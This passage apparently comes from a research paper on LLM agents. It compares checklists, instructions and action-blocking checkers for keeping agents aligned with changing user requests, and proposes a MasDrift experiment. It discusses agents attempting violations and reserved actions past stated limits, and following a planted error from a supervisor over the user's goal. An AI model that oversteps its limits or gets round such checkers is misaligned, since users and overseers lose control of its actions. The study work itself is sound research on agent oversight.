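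*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) comes closest to testing this, though it uses single agents. The agents work through projects such as bookings while the user cancels some steps and changes others. A program tracks the current state and either shows it to the agent as a checklist, instructs the agent based on it, or blocks actions that violate it. The checklist failed with both open-weight models at every project size, and reasoning at each turn made up for this only with a frontier model. Blocking gave similar results regardless of the agent's ability, because the remaining errors came from how the program tracked the state. In terms of the simple model, blocking makes *r* and *k* almost irrelevant but still depends on *c*.

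MasDrift would be a practical place to run the full comparison because its tasks and software are public. The hierarchies could stay as they are, with an added condition in which workers can open the user's request in a shared store. Because agents might not open it, the experiment would need one version that tells them to check the store again before acting and another that inserts the request into every prompt. The check at each action should run both with and without the inserted request, to separate the effects that the existing defence combines.

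The experimenters should count attempted violations as well as completed ones, because a checker can block an action without making the agent more faithful to the goal. They should also record whether each agent had received the limit before it acted. The main problem would be getting the limit to the agents if violations fell only when the request was in the prompt, and compliance if agents kept attempting reserved actions after receiving the limit. In some runs, the experimenters could plant an error in the posted goal and compare how many agents followed it with how many followed the same error in one supervisor's message.
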